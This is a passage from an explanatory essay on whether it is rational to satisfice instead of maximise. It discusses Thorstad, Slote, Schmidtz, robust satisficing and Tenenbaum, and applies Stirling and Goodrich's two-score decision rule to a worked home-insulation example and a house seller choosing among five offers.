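Someone has to choose that limit, as well as b, the attributes, their weights and how far ahead to look. Each choice takes thought, and the agent could also think about how much thought to give it. If the agent had to decide how to make every decision before making it, it could never begin. Philosophers call this the regress problem. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement, who can choose an amount directly, first choose a method for deciding on an amount, or first choose a way of choosing a method.

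The political theorist Jon Elster argued that satisficing can avoid this problem, because the agent can decide to stop deliberating and act. Thorstad replies that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. A satisficer also needs an aspiration level, a search order and a way of adjusting the level, and could deliberate about all of these. The objection applies equally to the two-score rule, which replaces the aspiration level with b and a menu.

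Thorstad's own answer is to judge acts and methods of deciding separately. Either is rational if no available alternative has a higher expected utility, but a method's expected utility also takes into account the effort of deciding. An agent may therefore use a rational method and still choose an irrational act.

Suppose the homeowner values a daily kilowatt-hour at $90 and takes the first plan worth its price. If the installer who offers loft insulation comes first, the homeowner gains heat worth $580 more than the price, compared with $630 for wall insulation. An energy consultant would have found the better plan but charges $200, which is $150 more than the $50 improvement. If these are the only two methods available, taking the first acceptable plan is therefore rational, even though wall insulation is the better plan.

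On this view, the agent has to solve only the problems in which it has real options, so it can act without first solving an infinite series of them. People probably have such options only at the first few levels. At higher levels, the rational choice may be to do nothing, because thinking about how to think about a method would take more effort than the result would be worth.

A critic could object that this explains what would make a method rational, but not how a limited agent could find it. To know that the consultant isn't worth $200, the homeowner needs some idea of how much better the consultant's choice would be. Thorstad notes that people often rely on feelings that arise while they think to handle such questions, without forming explicit beliefs about their own reasoning.

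A designer can spare a machine much of the difficulty by making the higher-level choices in advance. Goodrich and colleagues compared three values of b in simulations of the boat. The boat overshot the island and had to turn back with the highest value, and didn't make full use of the currents with the lowest. The middle value gave the shortest time of the three, and a controller with b fixed at that value would not have to choose how bold to be.

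## Is it rational to settle for good enough?

An agent that can't work out which option is best has an obvious reason to accept a good one. Philosophers have argued more about a harder case, in which the agent knows of a better option, could take it just as easily, and still chooses one that is merely good enough.

### The maximiser's dilemma

*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper defending maximisation, describes a seller called Moe who has five buyers for his house. Each offers 20% more than the one before. Moe knows all the prices in advance, the buyers will honour their offers whenever he decides, and no time passes between offers. He cares only about the price.

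If the first offer is $100,000, the others are $120,000, $144,000, $172,800 and $207,360. A satisficer who regards anything over $150,000 as good enough could take the fourth offer and give up $34,560.

A maximiser can put a dilemma to anyone who defends stopping at the fourth offer:

- Perhaps stopping saves something, such as time or worry. The seller should then count that saving along with the price. If it is worth more than $34,560, the fourth offer is the best one, and a seller who takes it is maximising with costs included.
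- Perhaps stopping saves nothing, as in Moe's case. The seller then knowingly takes less for no reason.

The first half of the dilemma covers many everyday examples. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan was on holiday on the Italian Riviera and chose to stay there, although she could have gone on to Rome and would have been happier there. *We Are Optimizers* supposes that she had seven days left, that a day was worth 10 units on the Riviera and 12 in Rome, and that the journey would take a day and its hassle would take away 2 units. Staying is then worth 7 × 10 = 70, and leaving is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, so she loses nothing by staying. These figures are hypothetical, however, so they show only that she could have been maximising.

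The philosopher Michael Slote is the best-known defender of the view that it can be rational to settle for good enough even when a better option is available. In his example, a house seller has modest wants and so accepts a good offer at once, although waiting a few days for a higher one would carry no cost or risk. As Byron explains, Slote compares rationality with morality. Morality doesn't usually require heroism, so perhaps rationality doesn't always require choosing the best option.

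Byron illustrates the difficulty with someone who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and prefers the Zinfandel. That preference presumably reflects all the person's reasons for choosing between them, so it is hard to see what reason is left for opening the Shiraz.

Schmidtz makes a similar point in *Rationality within Reason*. If a seller has offers of $200,000 and $210,000 and both are satisfactory, being satisfactory can't be a reason to prefer the lower one. He also doubts that common sense supports Slote. Refusing a good offer is risky in real housing markets, which is why people think a seller may take one at once. Slote removes the risk from the example but still relies on that intuition.

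A satisficer could answer that this begs the question, because it assumes that a higher price always gives the seller a further reason. *We Are Optimizers* accepts this objection and offers a different argument. Moe has to explain why the fourth offer is good enough and the third is not, when the only difference is that the fourth is 20% higher. If 20% matters there, he must also explain why it stops mattering between the fourth and the fifth.

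A real seller might have an answer, for example that $150,000 would pay off the mortgage. Moe doesn't, because in the example every extra dollar is equally valuable to him. The maximiser is therefore right about this case, but only because the example leaves out anything that could make a particular price especially important.

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, suggests that defenders and critics of satisficing are often discussing different kinds of choice. In the first kind, a person aims at the best option but chooses a less good one because another consideration counts against the best, as Greenspan might have done to avoid the journey. In the second, a person rejects the better option because the good enough one already gives them what they really want. Defenders tend to show that the first kind can be reasonable, while critics attack the second.

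### Settling on one goal for the sake of others

Schmidtz accepts that satisficing needs a further purpose, and argues that satisficing on one goal can serve a person's other goals. Someone buying a house also has a career, a family and limited time. Trying to do as well as possible on one goal can make life as a whole go worse.

A buyer with an aspiration level can stop at the first house that meets it and use the remaining time for something else. A buyer who instead sets aside a month and takes the best house found by the end would keep looking for nearly four more weeks after finding an acceptable house on the third day. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted and decided to take the first house that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, and he bought it.

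Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes most sense when people know exactly what they are looking for and when little is at stake. The more they already know about the options, the more reason they have to pick the best.

A maximiser can say that Rosenberg was maximising with the effort of searching included. Schmidtz replies with the example of buying toothpaste. Working out exactly when further search stops being worthwhile would take a shopper more trouble than any toothpaste is worth. The shopper can have a good reason to stop without calculating that stopping is best.

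This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that satisficers are secretly calculating as maximisers do. It leaves the maximiser's standard in place, though, because the reason to settle for a toothpaste is still that life as a whole goes better. Schmidtz agrees that satisficing is a strategy for pursuing the best life overall, and he would tell Moe to take the fifth offer.

### Options that can't be compared

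Sometimes no life is best overall. Schmidtz imagines having to choose between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. He values both for their own sake and has no common measure for them. He can still reject any option that serves neither, including endless hesitation, but he may simply have to pick from those that remain.

This avoids the second half of the dilemma. Someone who stays with the family doesn't knowingly take less, because neither option is better.

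Schmidtz also borrows a case from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that, whatever day the immortal drinks it, waiting one more day would have been better. Yet never drinking it would be worst of all. It is therefore rational to pick a day, such as New Year's Eve, and accept less than was available. Even here, Schmidtz sees some maximising, because picking any day is better than waiting for ever.

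*We Are Optimizers* answers that people can usually compare options well enough to maximise. In its example, a highway engineer chooses between three road surfaces. Porous asphalt drains best, hot-rolled asphalt is easiest to lay, and concrete lasts longest. If the engineer gives drainage a weight of .2, ease of laying .1 and durability .7, porous asphalt scores .59, hot-rolled asphalt .66 and concrete .70, so concrete is the best choice. Other engineers might choose other weights, but this engineer only needs weights that reflect their own priorities.

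According to the paper, satisficing also fails if the engineer has no view at all about the weights, because judging only one surface good enough implies that it is better than the others, and therefore the best.

That last argument works only if a single surface passes. The engineer could require a surface to last 15 years and to drain a certain amount of rain. If two surfaces met both requirements, the engineer would know that each is good enough without knowing which is better. Simon's job-seeker likewise sets separate minimums for salary and climate.

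The two-score rule is less useful here than Simon's because the options that happened to be available would determine how it weighed the cause against the family.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, defend satisficing when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. They imagine a student choosing a college, mainly for its field biology. The student can't know whether the best professor will leave, whether biology will still be appealing in two years, or how life at the college will feel. Any probabilities the student put on these things would be invented.

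They recommend asking instead what result would be good enough, and which option would still give that result if the estimates turned out to be badly wrong. In their example, Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one. If one leaves Brown, the student still has two, so Brown is the more robust choice.

They call this robust satisficing. It uses info-gap decision theory, which defines an option's robustness as the largest error in the estimates that still leaves the result good enough.

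Suppose the homeowner from the earlier examples isn't sure how much heat two of the plans would save. Nobody has looked inside the walls, so the homeowner treats an error of 20 kilowatt-hours a day for the walls as comparable to an error of 5 for the loft. Robustness is the gap between the estimate and the required saving, divided by that unit of error:

| Plan | Estimated saving | Unit of error | Robustness if 15 is enough | Robustness if 20 is enough |
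|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall insulation | 37 | 20 | 22 ÷ 20 = 1.1 | 17 ÷ 20 = .85 |
| Loft insulation | 22 | 5 | 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 | 2 ÷ 5 = .4 |

If 15 is enough, loft insulation is more robust, although its estimated saving is smaller. Wall insulation is more robust if the homeowner needs 20. The result depends on a preset level, as Simon's rule does, and on the units of error. If both plans used the same unit, the plan with the higher estimate would always rank first.

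*We Are Optimizers* objects that the college example relies on probabilities. Schwartz and colleagues deny this, because the student only counts how many professors could leave. They are right that the calculation contains no probabilities, but if all three biologists at Brown were about to retire, the count would be a poor reason to go there. The student therefore needs at least some sense of which errors to take seriously.

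*We Are Optimizers* also cites the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, who argued that the method is a form of minimax, the rule of choosing the option that does best if the worst happens. Schwartz and colleagues reply that one can't always say what the worst would be, and that they want a good enough result in as many circumstances as possible, not insurance against disaster. Sniedovich's other objection is harder to answer. The method measures how far the truth can move from a single starting estimate, but under severe uncertainty that estimate may be a wild guess.

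Schwartz and colleagues say that the student who uses robust satisficing is still maximising confidence in a good enough result. They argue that this is the right thing to maximise when probabilities are missing, even for someone with unlimited computing power, because more computation wouldn't supply the probabilities.

Robust satisficing gives Moe no reason to take the fourth offer. If he needed $150,000 and thought the buyers might pay less than they had promised, a robust satisficer in his position would take the fifth offer, which could shrink by 28% before it was too low, compared with 13% for the fourth.

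### Goals that require doing enough

In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum states the dilemma in terms of two rules. A general rule lets an agent choose any option above some threshold because it is good enough. A seller with offers of $150,000 and $160,000 at the same time could then take the lower one, which seems plainly irrational. A restricted rule allows settling only in certain circumstances, such as when holding out would mean weeks of anxiety. This rule is more believable, but a maximiser can explain settling in that case by counting the anxiety against holding out.

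Satisficers can reply that a seller *may* accept the first good offer but doesn't have to, whereas maximising seems to require either accepting it or refusing it. Tenenbaum thinks maximisers can also explain why both choices are allowed. A rough rule of thumb may not distinguish between nearby prices, and a seller may have no precise view of how much money a quiet month is worth.

He thinks the usual defences of satisficing depend too much on special assumptions. Some appeal to a virtue of moderation, some to the way people evaluate things, and some to values that have no common measure. Others treat satisficing as second best, suitable for agents with limited minds. He wants a defence that would apply even to a perfectly rational agent with unlimited time to think.

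His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. The argument goes as follows:

1. At any moment, Mary would rather sing for one more second than start training. One second makes no noticeable difference to her marathon.
2. If she acts on that preference every time, she never trains, and ends up with a result she finds unacceptable.
3. No particular second was the mistake. Her conduct over the whole period is irrational, even if each choice was rational when she made it.
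4. So it must be rational for her to stop singing and train at some moments when she would rather sing.
5. She shouldn't do this at every moment either, because then she would never sing.
6. There is no exact maximum amount of singing that is compatible with the marathon, or at least none that she could know. She succeeds if she does enough of both.

If this is right, Mary avoids the dilemma, because she is neither settling to save time or effort nor turning down a better total that she could identify.

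A maximiser would probably dispute the first step. Each second of singing might slightly reduce Mary's chance of finishing the marathon, and she should stop when that loss outweighs a second's pleasure. This keeps the standard theory, but only by assuming that Mary has extremely precise attitudes to singing and running, and Tenenbaum sees no reason why a rational person must have them. His own account conflicts with standard theories of rational choice, which require preferences to be transitive. As he acknowledges, Mary's are not: she always prefers to sing for one more second, but prefers a moderate amount of singing to the total she would reach that way.

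The argument gives the two-score rule only limited support. If Mary applied the rule to each second separately, she would go on singing, because every second has a benefit and does no noticeable harm. She would have to score whole training plans instead. Tenenbaum also thinks that "enough" has no exact boundary in such cases, but the two-score test sets one at b. Moe makes a single choice between known prices and has no long-term project of this kind to appeal to.

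### The five offers under the two-score rule

In Moe's case as it stands, no offer has any cost. Total rejectability is therefore zero, and he can't calculate the shares. Suppose instead that he would pay the same legal fee whichever offer he took. Each offer then has a rejectability of .20:

| Offer | Price | Selectability | Passes at b = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | .134 | no |
| 2 | $120,000 | .161 | no |
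| 3 | $144,000 | .194 | no |
| 4 | $172,800 | .232 | yes |
| 5 | $207,360 | .279 | yes |

If Moe used only this test and took the first offer that passed, he would take the fourth, and the maximiser's objection would fully apply. But Stirling and colleagues also remove dominated options. The fifth offer is more selectable than the fourth and no more rejectable, so only the fifth remains, which the maximiser would also choose.

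Wall and loft insulation both pass the filters. If b = 1 is exactly how the homeowner weighs heat against money, choosing loft insulation means knowingly accepting the worse option, since it has the lower net score.

The homeowner may not have such an exact view, and might find any b from .9 to 1.3 reasonable. Loft insulation overtakes wall insulation at about 1.15, so neither is better over the whole range, and the homeowner can reasonably take either. The homeowner's uncertainty about b then justifies taking loft insulation. Passing the test would not be enough, because it only shows that loft insulation is worth its price.

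Passing both filters isn't always enough, even for a homeowner or a region that is unsure about b. Tchangani's waste plan IIA passes both at b = 1, but a region that considered any b from .9 to 1.3 reasonable would know that plan IIC was better, because IIC has the higher net score throughout that range. Stirling and colleagues write that "there are no bad choices" among the options that pass both filters. That may be true in the sense that each option's benefits justify its drawbacks, but some can still be clearly worse than others.

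### Rewriting satisficing as maximising

A maximiser can also try to win by redescribing the rule. Let

f(u) = 1 if option u is acceptable, and 0 if it isn't.

If at least one option is acceptable, a satisficer who picks an acceptable one gets the highest available value of f, so every satisficer maximises something.

But the same trick works for any rule. Someone who always takes the third plan on the list maximises a function that gives the third plan 1 and the others 0, and someone who deliberately takes the worst plan maximises one that gives the worst plan 1. Saying that people maximise is informative only if we can say what they maximise before seeing what they choose. If Moe took the fourth offer, he would maximise f but not money, which is what he cares about.

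The rewriting also fails when no option is acceptable. Every option then has an f of 0, so the maximiser may take any of them, whereas the satisficer would reject them all. To fix this, the maximiser needs the extra option of walking away, with a value between 0 and 1.

Byron describes a more serious version of the argument, in which whatever makes an option good enough counts toward its utility. If a car is good enough because it is reliable, affordable and quick to find, then the buyer's utility should include reliability, money and time. This can be a reasonable account of what the buyer wants, but it needs evidence that the buyer weighs these things against each other, and a utility that someone constructs after the purchase to fit the choice isn't evidence of that.

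The two-score rule seems open to such a reduction, because the satisficing set maximises praxeic utility. Goodrich and colleagues define the set that way. But Stirling and colleagues point out in a footnote that the set's members "do not necessarily inherit any superlative attributes".

The footnote is right about the options, because an option that barely passes is in the set along with one that passes easily. The agent also has very little to do to maximise, because it can test each option separately once it has the scores.

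A better test is whether one fixed utility can account for the agent's choices on different menus. An agent that recomputes its shares for each menu and picks the highest net score fails this test. It picks wall insulation from the four original plans but loft insulation when only those two are available, and no fixed ranking of the plans gives both results. If the agent instead keeps the original scores, or takes its exchange rate from outside the menu, its net score is an ordinary utility and the agent is maximising it. The agent that recomputes its shares does depart from maximisation, but an installer could exploit it by choosing which brochures to show.

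The word "optimising" can be used just as loosely. Stirling and colleagues describe how a control engineer designs an "optimal" controller. The engineer chooses weights for error and effort, calculates the best controller for those weights, and tests it. If the balance isn't right, the engineer adjusts the weights and repeats the process until the performance is acceptable. Each controller is the best one for its weights, but the engineer chose the final weights by satisficing.

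### What a second score adds

A single utility can already include costs. If the homeowner values saving one kilowatt-hour of heat a day at $100, each plan's net value is its daily saving in kilowatt-hours times $100, minus its price. This gives $1,000 for wall insulation, $800 for loft insulation, −$600 for the curtains and −$1,200 for the windows. These values are 10,000 times the net scores at b = 1, so they lead to the same choice.

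One possible advantage of the two-score test is that it can reject every option, which a ranking alone can't do. Stirling and colleagues open their paper with the principle that an agent can't rationally choose an option without knowing that it is good enough, even if the agent knows of nothing better.

However, a maximiser can reject every option on offer if its utility has a meaningful zero. If every plan costs more than its heat is worth to the homeowner, and "buy nothing" is included as an option with a value of zero, a homeowner who maximises utility will buy nothing.

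With normalised scores, the two-score test can't reject every option when b is at most 1. The homeowner would have to raise b to reject a bad menu, and couldn't tell from the shares alone when to do that.

The test also gives the agent several defensible options instead of a single winner. If the wall installer goes out of business, the homeowner already knows that loft insulation is worth its price. But a single utility can identify the same options, because wall and loft insulation are the only two plans with a positive net value at $100.

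The strongest argument for keeping two scores is that they show the trade-off. Net values of $1,000 and $800 don't show that wall insulation costs $1,300 more and saves 15 kilowatt-hours more a day. Someone who values heat differently from the homeowner can easily redo the comparison with separate scores, but can't do much with the two totals. Goodrich and colleagues make a related point about machines. Designers usually combine a controller's goal and its running costs into one index before they look for the best input. If they keep the scores separate, they can change b without rebuilding either score.

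Separate scores also let an agent reach some conclusions before settling on an exchange rate. A homeowner who knows only that b is between .8 and 1.3 can already reject the windows and the curtains and keep both kinds of insulation. A maximiser using a single utility needs an exchange rate before reaching any conclusion, although a careful one could try several.

These benefits come from keeping gains and costs separate, and don't require converting them into shares. A plain list of heat savings and prices would show the homeowner the same trade-off, and adding another plan wouldn't change the figures for the existing ones.
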